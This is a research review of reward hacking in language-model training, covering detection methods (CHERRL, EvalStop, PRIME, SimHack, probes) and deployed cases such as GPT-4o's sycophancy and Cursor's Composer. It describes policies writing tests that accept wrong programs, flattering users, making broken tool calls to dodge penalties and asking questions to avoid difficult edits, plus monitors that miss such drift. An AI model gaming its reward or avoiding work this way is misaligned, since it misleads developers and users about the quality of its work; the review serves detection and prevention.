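Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL around a language-model judge with a known bias. One judge scores each response from 0 to 1 against written criteria, which gives a clean score. A second judge checks whether the response has one particular feature, such as praise for itself. The policy trains on

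clean score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, 0 if not)

The clean score serves as the gold reward. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on two datasets, VerInstruct (following instructions) and HealthBench (medical questions). They tried four features on each: certain words, a warm closing phrase, self-praise and a fixed format. Six of the eight combinations produced reward hacking. The exceptions were the warm closing on VerInstruct and the fixed format on HealthBench. The researchers suspect these features were so rare there that the policy seldom had a chance to earn the bonus.

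The onset is the first step at which two measures both pass their thresholds. One is the average gap between the proxy reward and the clean score, where a gap of 0.1 means that a fifth of the responses earned the bonus. The other is the share of top-scoring responses that have the feature. Since no pair of thresholds is obviously right, the researchers tried 12 pairs, with gaps from 0.08 to 0.12 and shares from 15% to 30%. They used the most common onset step as the reference and reported the earliest and latest as a range.

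| Dataset and feature | Onset (step) | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, warm closing | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench, certain words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct, certain words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct, fixed format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio is the odds that a good response has the feature, divided by the odds that a poor one does. It covers responses from the first 60 steps, before any hacking, and counts a response as good if its clean score is above 0.5. If 20% of poor responses and 12% of good ones contained self-praise, the ratio would be about 0.55.

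Within each dataset, runs with a higher ratio had an earlier onset. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary training for good answers also reinforces features that tend to accompany them, so the policy produces those features more often and finds the bonus sooner. A feature that accompanies poor answers loses reward at first. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on six runs. The ratios for the features with early onsets are close to 1, so the clearest contrast is between self-praise, which tended to accompany poor answers, and features unrelated to quality. The ratio doesn't measure how often the policy produces a feature at the start, which probably matters too.

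A larger bonus made the favoured feature spread faster in HealthBench but not in VerInstruct. In HealthBench, the favoured words reached 20% of top-scoring responses at step 139 with a bonus of 0.3, at step 93 with 0.5 and at step 80 with 1.0. In VerInstruct, the fixed format reached 20% at about step 170 whatever the bonus. When asked for this format directly, the policy produced it only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. The closed-form optimum shows how far a bias could eventually shift a policy, but the time this takes also depends on how easily the policy can produce the favoured feature.

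The self-praise bonus did the most damage to the trained policies. On HealthBench, the starting model scored 42.8, a policy trained on the clean score alone scored 47.4, and the policy trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1. The bonus also lowered the VerInstruct policy's score on a test of following instructions, from 31.7 before training to 23.7.

### Locating the onset afterwards

Wang, Hao and colleagues then built a language-model agent to find these onsets. It could read the prompts, responses, visible scores and scoring criteria from each step, but not the clean scores or the planted feature. The agent compared early and late responses, guessed what had changed, counted how often the change appeared at different steps, and searched more closely around the steps where the count rose.

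They compared it with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and with simpler monitors that read the policy's reasoning and answers at 16 evenly spaced steps. The errors below are totals over all runs in which a detector found hacking.

| Detector | Distance from reference onsets | Distance outside the ranges | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 120 steps | 11 steps | 0 of 6 |
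| Purpose-built agent, Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code running Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 80 | 0 |
| Claude Code running Claude models | 269–420 | 86–329 | 0 |
| Reasoning monitor | 217 | 172 | 3 |
| Reasoning monitor that also saw scores | 300 | 255 | 3 |

The best agent's estimate of the onset was off by 20 steps per run on average. Most of that error came from the VerInstruct format run, where the estimate was 82 steps late but still within the wide range of plausible onsets. Its errors on the other five runs added up to 38 steps. In repeated trials on four of the runs, its estimates had a typical spread of about 8 steps, compared with more than 160 for the basic reasoning monitor.

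Both reasoning monitors missed all three HealthBench runs. They judged each step separately, so they could not detect that friendly closing lines, which seem harmless in any single medical answer, had become more common. Each monitor also saw only 48 responses per run and used about a sixteenth as many tokens as the best agent, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the method rather than the amount of text.

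The agent worked on complete logs, a procedure the paper's appendix describes as "offline retrospective detection". The 120 steps therefore measure its error in dating the onset, not how quickly it would have raised an alarm. During a live run, it would have had to recognise the feature when perhaps a fifth of responses had it, without seeing the later responses, where it was everywhere. The comparison also left out the two runs without hacking, so it gives no false-alarm rate.

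The detector was less reliable at explaining the drift than at dating its onset. In the HealthBench run with favoured words, it attributed the drift to growing length, although its evidence included the phrase "feel free", which was part of the planted bias. A developer who acted on that explanation would have corrected the wrong feature.

### Stopping a run when its test scores fall

The simplest alarm for a live run is a fall in an independent measure of quality. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea for companies that run many customers' training jobs on shared computers. Its rule stops an RLHF job when the evaluation score falls twice in a row, and keeps the best version of the model so far.

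The researchers simulated all the jobs by generating score curves from formulas, without training any language models. In 60% of the RLHF jobs, the evaluation score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then declined, a pattern based on the results of Gao and colleagues. In the other 40%, it kept rising. The researchers added random noise to the scores and compared the rule with two alternatives.

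| Stopping rule | Precision | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation score falls twice in a row | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Training loss stops improving | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Stop every RLHF job at a fixed point | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |

Precision is the share of stopped jobs that were hacking, recall is the share of hacking jobs that the rule stopped, and the false-alarm rate is the share of healthy jobs that it stopped. The rule in the last row should have a false-alarm rate of 100% among healthy RLHF jobs. Its reported rate is lower, which suggests that the healthy jobs also include other kinds of fine-tuning that the rule does not stop. For healthy RLHF jobs alone, EvalStop's false-alarm rate would be about 2.3%.

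Stopping jobs when the training loss plateaued was no better than picking RLHF jobs at random. Of the jobs stopped this way, 57.0% were hacking, almost exactly the proportion among all RLHF jobs. This follows from the design of the simulation, in which the loss levelled off at similar points in hacking and healthy jobs.

EvalStop's results also depend on the assumed curves. With noise of 0.05, the top of the range that the researchers consider realistic, precision fell to 91.3% and recall to 88.9%, and false alarms rose to 7.2%. The simulation also assumes that scores in healthy runs never level off. If a real run reached a plateau and only noise remained, any three successive scores would have a one-in-six chance of being in falling order, which would make the rule stop the run. Stopping would do little harm if the best version had already appeared, but a developer couldn't treat the alarm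 as a sign of reward hacking.

The alarm also comes late. The simulated jobs were evaluated after every 15% of training. A job that peaked at 60% would show its first fall at 75% and its second at 90%, so the rule would stop it with 10% of training left. Evaluating every 5% instead raised the computing time saved from 9.9% to 24.1%. At any interval, the alarm comes after the decline starts, because the rule relies on falls that have already happened.

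The rule would fail if its evaluation shared the reward model's bias. In the bold-text experiment, AlpacaEval scores improved while bold text and lists became more common in the responses, so EvalStop would probably not have stopped those runs.

### Measuring how much reasoning the policy needs

An alarm could instead be based on signs that the policy is taking a shortcut. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) reason that exploiting a loophole is usually easier than doing the task. They cut off a model's written reasoning at several points, make it answer immediately, and record the reward at each point. The score is the area under the resulting curve. A model that can earn the full reward only after 80% of its reasoning scores 0.2, while one that can do so after 10% scores 0.9, which suggests that most of its reasoning did not contribute to its answer.

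The tests used maths and coding tasks with planted loopholes. In one, the problem's ID number was the correct answer, and in another, the checker accepted any negative number. During training on problems with the leaked answer, the detector's score rose sharply once hacking began, but it stayed flat in a run without hacking. KL divergence and reasoning length changed similarly in both runs, so neither could distinguish them.

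The alarm threshold is the starting model's average score, so setting it requires no labelled examples of hacking. On maths problems with and without the leaked answer, the method's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is at most 1, was close to 1.0. A 72-billion-parameter model reading the reasoning scored about 0.7. On coding problems, the method scored about 0.6 and the 72-billion-parameter model scored under 0.1.

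The score rises when hacking starts, so it can detect hacking quickly but hasn't been shown to give advance warning. It also rests on the assumptions that the starting model doesn't already hack and that good answers need reasoning. Wang and colleagues warn that a model that learns to reason at unnecessary length would have a higher score without any hacking. They call some of the flaws they studied "reward model loopholes", but these are altered checking programs and involve no reward model learned from comparisons.

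### Flagging individual responses

Developers could also have another model read responses and flag the suspicious ones. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models this way on 5,021 responses from six public datasets. The best overall, Qwen 3.5 Flash, had an AUROC of 0.962, meaning a 96.2% chance that it rates a randomly chosen hacked response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. It wrongly flagged 3.5% of clean responses. Of the models tested on all six datasets, the four strongest were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on long tasks involving tools than on the rest.

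This task differs from dating an onset, but a developer could track the share of flagged responses over time. If hacked and clean responses were about equally common in the benchmark, the model's 93.1% accuracy implies that it caught roughly 90% of the hacks. It would then flag 3.5% of responses in a run without hacks, 4.4% when 1% were hacks, and about 12% when 10% were. With 1,000 responses per step, the rise at 1% would be hard to distinguish from chance, but the rise at 10% would be obvious. These estimates assume that the false-alarm rate stays constant as the policy's style changes, which the benchmark didn't test.

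In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) looked for reward hacking in a model's activations as it writes. They fine-tuned two copies of each of three 7- or 8-billion-parameter models, one on ordinary instructions and one on examples of reward hacking, then trained a classifier to tell the two copies' activations apart. They then applied the classifier to models fine-tuned on a mix of both kinds of data. When only 5% of the mix was hacking examples, the classifier's F1 score against GPT-4o's judgements was 0.91 for Falcon, 0.90 for Qwen and 0.76 for Llama.

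The paper reports that signals often emerge early, by which it means early in a response. The signal was strongest near the beginning of the reasoning in Llama and near the end in Qwen. The models learned to hack from examples rather than through reinforcement learning, so the experiment had no onset to predict.

### Forecasting the onset before training starts

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to predict the onset before a run begins. They recorded 325 reinforcement-learning runs on LeetCode programming problems. In most runs, the policy could earn full reward by writing its own test function that accepted a wrong program. In the others, it could do so by memorising the examples in the question. They defined the onset as the first step at which at least half of the responses were hacks.

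The simulator doesn't contain a language model. For each problem, it keeps the probabilities of three outcomes: a correct answer, a hack or something else. At each simulated step it draws outcomes for the scheduled problems and then updates the probabilities for every problem. Leaving aside a smoothing term, the update is

new shift = old shift + rate × (A × old shift + b)

The shift is how far training has moved the log odds of a hack (or of a correct answer) against "something else". Both a and b depend on the outcomes just drawn, in ways the simulator learns from real runs. The term b lets a hack on one problem make hacks on others more likely.

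For the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, all with the same settings. They then forecast the onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight settings that varied the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of responses per problem. Before forecasting, they sampled responses from the larger model to find its starting probabilities, but used none of its training runs. For comparison, they split ten real runs under each setting into two groups of five and used one group to predict the other.

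| Measure | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Rank correlation across settings | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Loss when predicting the early onsets | 0.079 | 0.083 |

The simulation beat real runs because onsets vary so much between repeated runs that five are a poor guide to the next five. The test also exaggerates the simulation's advantage. When ten runs are split into two equal groups, the two groups' averages lie equally far from the overall average, on opposite sides. A forecast of exactly the overall average would therefore have half the error of a forecast that used the other group's average. The same is roughly true of medians, so even a perfect forecast of the typical onset would have an error of about 12% here, and SimHack's error was close to that.

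Under one of the eight settings, both methods had an error of exactly zero, presumably because no run reached the threshold and the researchers recorded the final step as the onset. Without that setting, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%. The table's last row scores forecasts of the step by which a fifth of runs have begun hacking, and SimHack had almost no advantage there. A developer who wants to stop training early enough may care more about those early runs than about the median.

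The runs also showed that the starting rate of hacking is a poor predictor of onset by itself. Some policies that hacked more at the start took longer to reach the threshold. Sampling more responses per problem made the onset earlier, probably because rare hacks then turned up sooner. Putting easy problems first also made it earlier.

Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four new orderings of the problems, then tested them in real training. On average, hacking became dominant 96.6% later than with four standard orderings. Fitting the simulator took about 133 GPU-hours, and one real run of the larger model took 49, so the simulator would save computing time after about three candidate settings, not counting the initial sampling.

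### Asking the policy about its grader

SimHack forecasts a run from its settings, whereas Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, forecast it from what the policy has learned so far. They call this learned ability PRIME. Their main policy was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, trained with an incomplete set of tests that had three loopholes. They used a complete set of tests as the gold reward.

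At regular intervals, the policy answered three questions about each solution in a fixed collection of hacked solutions: whether it solves the task, whether the grader would accept it, and what loophole, if any, explains the difference. Two other language models rated the answers from 0 to 5. The PRIME score is the share of solutions for which all three answers earned at least 4.

The policy learned to judge correctness first, passing the researchers' threshold at about step 27. It learned to predict the grader by step 47 and to describe loopholes by step 103. Sustained hacking, defined as a rate of at least 25% at two evaluations in a row, began at step 164. The combined score passed 0.35 at step 124, a lead time of about 40 steps. The researchers call the 0.35 threshold descriptive and say that nearby values give the same ordering. They did not set it on some runs and then test it on new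 ones, so the lead time may be shorter on the next run.

The next table shows how much hacking followed 20 steps later, depending on the PRIME score and the rate of hacking at the time.

| PRIME score | Hacking now under 5% | Hacking now 5–15% | Hacking now 15–30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 12% | 25% |
| Middle | 18% | 31% | 48% |
| High | 37% | 56% | 63% |

A policy that hardly hacked but had a high score was soon hacking more than one that already hacked quite often but had a low score. This is the best evidence so far of a warning that precedes visible hacking. However, the score and the hacking rate both rise during training, so high scores probably come mostly from later checkpoints. The table accounts for the current hacking rate but not for the step number, which might be enough by itself to make part of the forecast.

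Beigi and colleagues also copied the policy at step 180, when it was hacking about 40% of the time, and changed the grader without telling the policy. When they closed two of the three loopholes, the policy moved to the remaining one, which soon accounted for 85 to 91% of its hacks. The policy became better at explaining that loophole 12 to 17 steps before it began using it more.

Another copy continued training with the complete tests. Hacking fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the PRIME score stayed at about 0.73. The score would have been wrong throughout that period as an alarm for current hacking, but it was informative about what the policy could still do. When the flawed tests returned, sustained hacking took 22 steps to reappear, compared with 164 the first time. Repairing a faulty reward may therefore change a policy's behaviour without removing what the policy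 learned before the repair.

### Estimating the chance of very rare hacks

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried to detect a growing tendency to hack while hacks were still too rare to count. It used importance sampling, which involves starting the model off with a few words of reasoning that are likely to lead to a hack, then correcting for how unlikely the model was to write those words itself. Suppose an opening leads to a hack 20% of the time, and the model is a millionth as likely to write it as the source that supplied it. That opening then contributes an estimate of 0.2 × 0.000001, or two in ten million.

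The openings came from a second copy of the same model that had learned to produce hacks without any reasoning. When the researchers let this copy reason, its text usually led towards a hack but still resembled the original model's writing. They tested the method on GPT-OSS-20B, a 20-billion-parameter open model, using coding problems with many kinds of loophole.

The method estimated the hacking rate very poorly. At the first checkpoint, it gave three in a billion, while the measured rate was about three in ten thousand. Early hacks mostly followed ordinary reasoning that happened to end in a bad program. At step 15, 62.5% of them contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass", so openings about cheating did not reflect how most hacks arose.

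The trend in the estimates was more useful. Using checkpoints up to about step 15, the trend perfectly separated the six cases in which hacking later exceeded 10% from the ten in which it didn't. The overall hacking rate passed 10% between steps 44 and 76, so the warning came roughly 30 to 60 steps ahead. But most of the ten negative cases came from models that had trained on unrelated data, and only two came from the model that was learning to hack. EleutherAI says this made the task too easy. The models also learned from example solutions instead of through reinforcement learning, where it is harder to know in advance which hacks to look for.

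### When checking the output is enough

A detector that reads a model's activations should at least do better than a simple check of the model's answers, but in one small test it did not. The test trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on arithmetic with a checker that also accepted the wrong answer produced by treating every minus sign as a plus. The prompt included that wrong answer as a hint, and the model soon copied it every time.

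A linear probe, a simple classifier on the model's activations, separated copied answers from honest ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.998. But comparing each answer with the hint identified every copy. The probe was close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.57, before the model started to write, when a warning would have been most useful. A second version of the task required several lines of working, which should have encouraged a better-disguised hack, but the model solved the problems honestly.

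This test used one small model with an unusually obvious hack, so it is weak evidence about whether probes can help with subtler ones. It shows that high accuracy isn't enough to justify a probe. The evidence that PRIME is useful is stronger, because its score provided information that the current rate of hacking did not.

### From automatic checks to learned reward models

SimHack, PRIME and the probe test all used coding or arithmetic tasks in which a program could check whether an answer was right. A reward model trained on comparisons is normally used where no such program exists. The harm may also be harder to count there, because a helpful answer with an unnecessary list is still partly good, whereas a program that cheats its tests has clearly failed. "Half of the responses are hacks" may have no clear meaning in a run that gradually adds formatting or flattery.

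CHERRL is closer to that situation because it uses open-ended tasks and a language-model judge. Its planted feature and separate clean score make it possible to measure the onset without a right answer. But the bonus for the planted feature is fixed and easy to define, whereas a reward model can learn several biases at once, and its errors on unfamiliar responses can shift as the policy changes during training.

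The variation between repeated runs very probably does carry over, since the 80 GPT-2 policies that Banerjee and colleagues trained against one reward also gave widely different results. A developer who tests an alarm on a single run therefore can't tell whether it would work on the next one. SimHack's approach could track a feature such as bold text instead of hacks, but it would need past runs to learn from, and retraining the reward model would probably make those runs less relevant.

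PRIME's questions may transfer less well because they depend on the policy's ability to describe a gap between the grader and the task. A policy can start writing longer answers because they score slightly higher, without having learned anything about the grader that it could describe. The comparison of hidden states by Huang and colleagues suggests that activations might still reveal such a tendency.

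A direct test would plant a few hundred pairs in the preference data, as in the bold-text experiment, and train several reward models and policies with different seeds. Control runs would use the same data without the planted pairs. A gold reward would determine when each onset occurred, and at each step the detectors would use only the records available so far. None of the tests described here did this, and none included the Cluster Separation Index or disagreement between reward models.

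## Deployed systems: documented cases and when they were noticed

Developers of a deployed system have no gold reward, so they find a fault when someone notices odd behaviour or a metric changes. OpenAI has published detailed accounts of two faults that reached ChatGPT users. Other developers have described smaller faults, including some they fixed during training.

Companies wrote these reports about their own systems, and most of the causes are inferred, because the company reports no comparison run without the suspected change. Companies also seldom publish the faults they catch early, so nobody can calculate from these cases what share of faults developers catch. If a company caught 95 faults out of 100 and described only two of the five it missed, outsiders would see two failures and no successes.

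### Flattery in GPT-4o, April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in early 2025. For each update, OpenAI tested many small changes to the training separately and then combined them. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The March entry comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, by New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025).

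| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | Users email Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT, and Altman asks colleagues to look into them |
| Before 24 April | The update does well in offline evaluations and in tests on a small number of users, but some expert testers say it feels slightly off |
| 24–25 April | OpenAI releases the update |
| 27 April | After two days of monitoring, OpenAI concludes that the model is misbehaving, and late that night it changes the model's standing instructions to limit the harm |
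| 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
| 2 May | OpenAI publishes its explanation |

The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting this behaviour.

A made-up example shows how changes that look harmless separately can do this. Suppose that before the update, flattery lowers a response's total reward by 0.10 points, and each of three changes raises the reward for flattery by 0.04 points. The table uses the closed-form optimum with β = 0.1 and a reference policy that flatters in 5% of its responses.

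| Changes included | Net reward for flattery | Responses that flatter |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.10 | 1.9% |
| One | −0.06 | 2.8% |
| All three | +0.02 | 6.0% |

In a test of 1,000 responses, a rise from 19 flattering responses to 28 could easily be chance, so someone testing each change separately might see nothing wrong. A rise from 19 to 60 would be obvious, but only to someone who tested the changes together and counted flattering responses.

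Before the launch, OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy, although its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

The A/B tests compared the new version with the old one on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. But the new reward also came from users' ratings, so the test was a poor check on it. If users tend to favor flattery, flattering responses would raise both the training reward and the test result.

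Expert testing was the only check that gave a warning, and accounts differ on how clear it was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in this version. In both accounts, OpenAI launched the update because the measured results were good.

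The accounts of the cause also differ in emphasis. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement published a few days earlier, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and described using thumbs ratings as its general practice. Only the later account describes them as an additional reward in this update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that staff traced the problem to overweighting exchanges that users had liked. All three accounts point to user feedback, but none gives the weight of the new reward or the rate of flattery before and after the update, so the size of the effect is unknown.

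Restoring the March version didn't fully solve the problem. Altman wrote that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the March version. Comparing the March and April versions would therefore have understated how far the model had moved. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalised and three died. The April version was in use for only a few days, and nobody has shown how many of these cases, if any, resulted from a change in the reward.

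The case fits the general definition of drift, because the combined reward no longer matched what OpenAI intended. Of the three kinds of drift, it is closest to data change, because a new group of people supplied some of the judgements. However, OpenAI doesn't say that it retrained a reward model on different comparisons, and it changed several other things at the same time.

### Heart reactions at Meta

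*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at Meta that measured the effect of adding a reward based on user reactions. The experiment used the "Love" reaction, a heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a response. About 0.1% of responses receive one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the probability that a response would receive a heart, using a million responses, a tenth of which had received one.

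They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and only the weight on hearts differed. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Responses containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
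| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average response to get one. The policy trained with the largest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly, especially when the user's message was unclear. Both policies trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

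Use of "bye" nearly tripled at the smaller weight and rose comparatively little more when that weight was tripled. Han and colleagues recorded no visible reward hacking at the smaller weight because they saw no repeated goodbyes. Reading responses revealed the obvious fault at the larger weight, while counting a single word revealed a change at both, though they had to know which word to count.

The experiment is better evidence about the cause than OpenAI's account, because the three versions were otherwise trained identically. But it had only one training run per weight, so some of the difference could come from the random seed. The 9.7% gain in hearts is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 18.7%. The calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one user can give many hearts.

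The reward model had passed a demanding test beforehand. Across ten earlier models, its average score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts from real users. Han and colleagues conclude that developers could use such scores, together with other checks, to decide whether to release a model. But none of those ten models had trained directly on hearts, so the test showed only that the scores were informative about ordinary models, not that they would stay informative once a policy had learned to raise them. In this case the scores correctly predicted more hearts, but getting more hearts did not mean the answers were better.

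### Goblins in ChatGPT, November 2025 to April 2026

In OpenAI's second case, its models had started to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. This was much less harmful than the first case but took much longer to explain. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the investigation.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Users complain that GPT-5.1 is overfamiliar. A safety researcher who has seen a few goblins asks for them to be included in a check of verbal habits, which finds that "goblin" has become 175% more common since the launch and "gremlin" 52% more common |
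| By March 2026 | Users and staff notice a larger increase with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis links it to a personality setting called "Nerdy" |
| Mid-March 2026 | OpenAI retires the Nerdy personality |
| By late April 2026 | Staff testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, notice goblins again |
| 29 April 2026 | OpenAI publishes its explanation |

The first check found the habit but not its cause, and the increase did not seem alarming. A word can become almost three times as common and still be rare. If it appears in one response in 1,000, a tester who reads 200 responses has an 18% chance of seeing it. OpenAI has not published the actual rates.

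The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Per response, it used the word about 78 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT. The personality's instructions asked for playful language, which could explain some of the difference, but the rise in mentions from one model to the next made OpenAI suspect the training.

To find the cause, researchers used Codex to compare responses the model had written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that contained neither word. They then checked how each reward signal scored the two groups. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to the responses containing either word in 76.2% of the datasets.

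If mentions of creatures had not affected the reward, this would have happened in about half of the datasets. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but even with only 21, a share this high would occur by chance about 1% of the time. The researchers picked the most striking of several reward signals they examined, which makes a chance result more likely than that. The concentration of goblins in the Nerdy personality is separate evidence for the same explanation.

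The comparison is less exact than a minimal-pair test, because the responses with goblins may have been more playful throughout. Like the win rates for bold text, the 76.2% figure doesn't measure how large the extra reward was.

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the prompt asked for that personality, but the model also mentioned goblins more often without that prompt. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both settings. The closed-form optimum doesn't predict this, because in it a reward on one prompt has no effect on another. A real policy uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a habit learned in one setting can appear in others.

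Reusing the model's responses as training data can then strengthen the habit:

1. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the highly rewarded responses mention goblins.
2. The policy mentions goblins more often.
3. Developers put some of its responses into the data for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples.
4. The next model learns the habit from those examples, even where the original reward doesn't apply.

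OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It also found unusual numbers of references to raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most references to frogs were legitimate. OpenAI warns that reused responses can also carry a habit into preference data, but doesn't report finding these words there.

This helps to explain why GPT-5.5 used the words even more than GPT-5.4, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality. GPT-5.5 had already started training when OpenAI found the cause, so removing the personality from ChatGPT could not remove its effects from that model. OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone suspected the Nerdy reward when that training began, but it retired the personality about four months after the first count in November.

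OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, it added an instruction not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, suppresses the habit without changing what the model learned.

This case began with a flawed reward for one setting. OpenAI doesn't say whether the reward came from a trained reward model, and it doesn't describe any change in the comparisons behind it. Reusing responses then changed the training data. Because both the rewards and the data changed, the case doesn't isolate the effect of retraining a reward model.

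### Faults that developers caught during training

MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, found that its reward model gave longer answers higher scores whether or not the reasoning was better. The reward model was a language model that compared the policy's response with a reference answer and gave a score of −1, 0 or 1. According to *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the company first tried to fix the bias before training the policy. It varied the length, source and quality of the responses in the reward model's training data, added examples designed to expose weaknesses, and refined the model's architecture. These measures often failed to prevent the bias from affecting the policy.

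MiniMax then began monitoring length throughout training, checking for responses that became longer and earned more reward without solving more tasks or reasoning more deeply. When it found this pattern, it immediately recalibrated the reward model. This case directly supports monitoring during training, because MiniMax had tried checking the reward model in advance and found that it wasn't enough. But MiniMax doesn't report thresholds, false-alarm rates or the number of recalibrations, so its account doesn't show how early it detected the pattern.

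Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a different fault that Microsoft found while training a reasoning model. The reward model predicted human ratings from 1 to 5. In an audit of responses written during training, 87.8% of those that broke the company's safety policy still scored 3 or more.

Averaging a safety score into the reward can still favour unsafe responses. If quality has a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, a well-written but unsafe response that scores 0.9 for quality and 0 for safety gets 0.63. A plain refusal that scores 0.3 for quality and 1 for safety gets 0.51, so training would favour the unsafe response. Microsoft AI instead gives the lowest possible reward to any response that its safety judge marks as breaking the policy, however well written it is. A harmful response that the judge wrongly passes can still earn a high reward.

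The 87.8% figure doesn't show how well the reward model separated policy-breaking responses from acceptable ones, because it comes without the number of responses or the scores of the acceptable ones. The audit was still useful because it used the language model's own responses. Older comparisons might have contained few policy-breaking responses of the kind the language model wrote.

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its Composer coding model on its users' reactions. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe two faults in how the company converted those reactions into rewards.

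Cursor's Composer model uses tools, for example to read files. Cursor originally discarded any training example in which the model called a tool incorrectly. This data-cleaning rule changed the training objective without changing any ratings, and Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. If a success earned 1 point and a failure lost 1, trying a task that the model completes 20% of the time would earn −0.6 points on average, while a broken call avoids this penalty by removing the example. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

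The second fault was harder to see. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, and asking a question avoided the risk of a bad edit, so Composer began to ask questions instead of writing difficult code. Questions are sometimes the right response, but the reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking and start editing. Cursor noticed through monitoring that Composer was making fewer edits, and changed the reward.

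Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of reward hacking is easier to notice when real users provide the feedback, because users complain when the model fails to do the work, whereas cheating in a simulated task only raises the score. The argument is convincing for broken tool calls and missing edits but weaker for flattery, since GPT-4o's test users liked the flattering version.

Neither of Cursor's faults is known to involve a reward model trained on comparisons. The company has also reported unexpected reward hacking in a later model, Composer 2.5, on artificial coding tasks. Cursor used automatic tests as the reward for those tasks, so this case has even less to do with preference data.

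### How developers refresh data and review rewards

Collecting preference data in regular batches is an established practice. Meta did so for Llama 2 in 2023, using responses from its latest models so that the reward model would remain accurate on them. Cursor's cycle is much faster, at about five hours. In each cycle, Cursor gathers billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current model, converts the users' reactions into rewards, updates the model and runs a set of evaluations.

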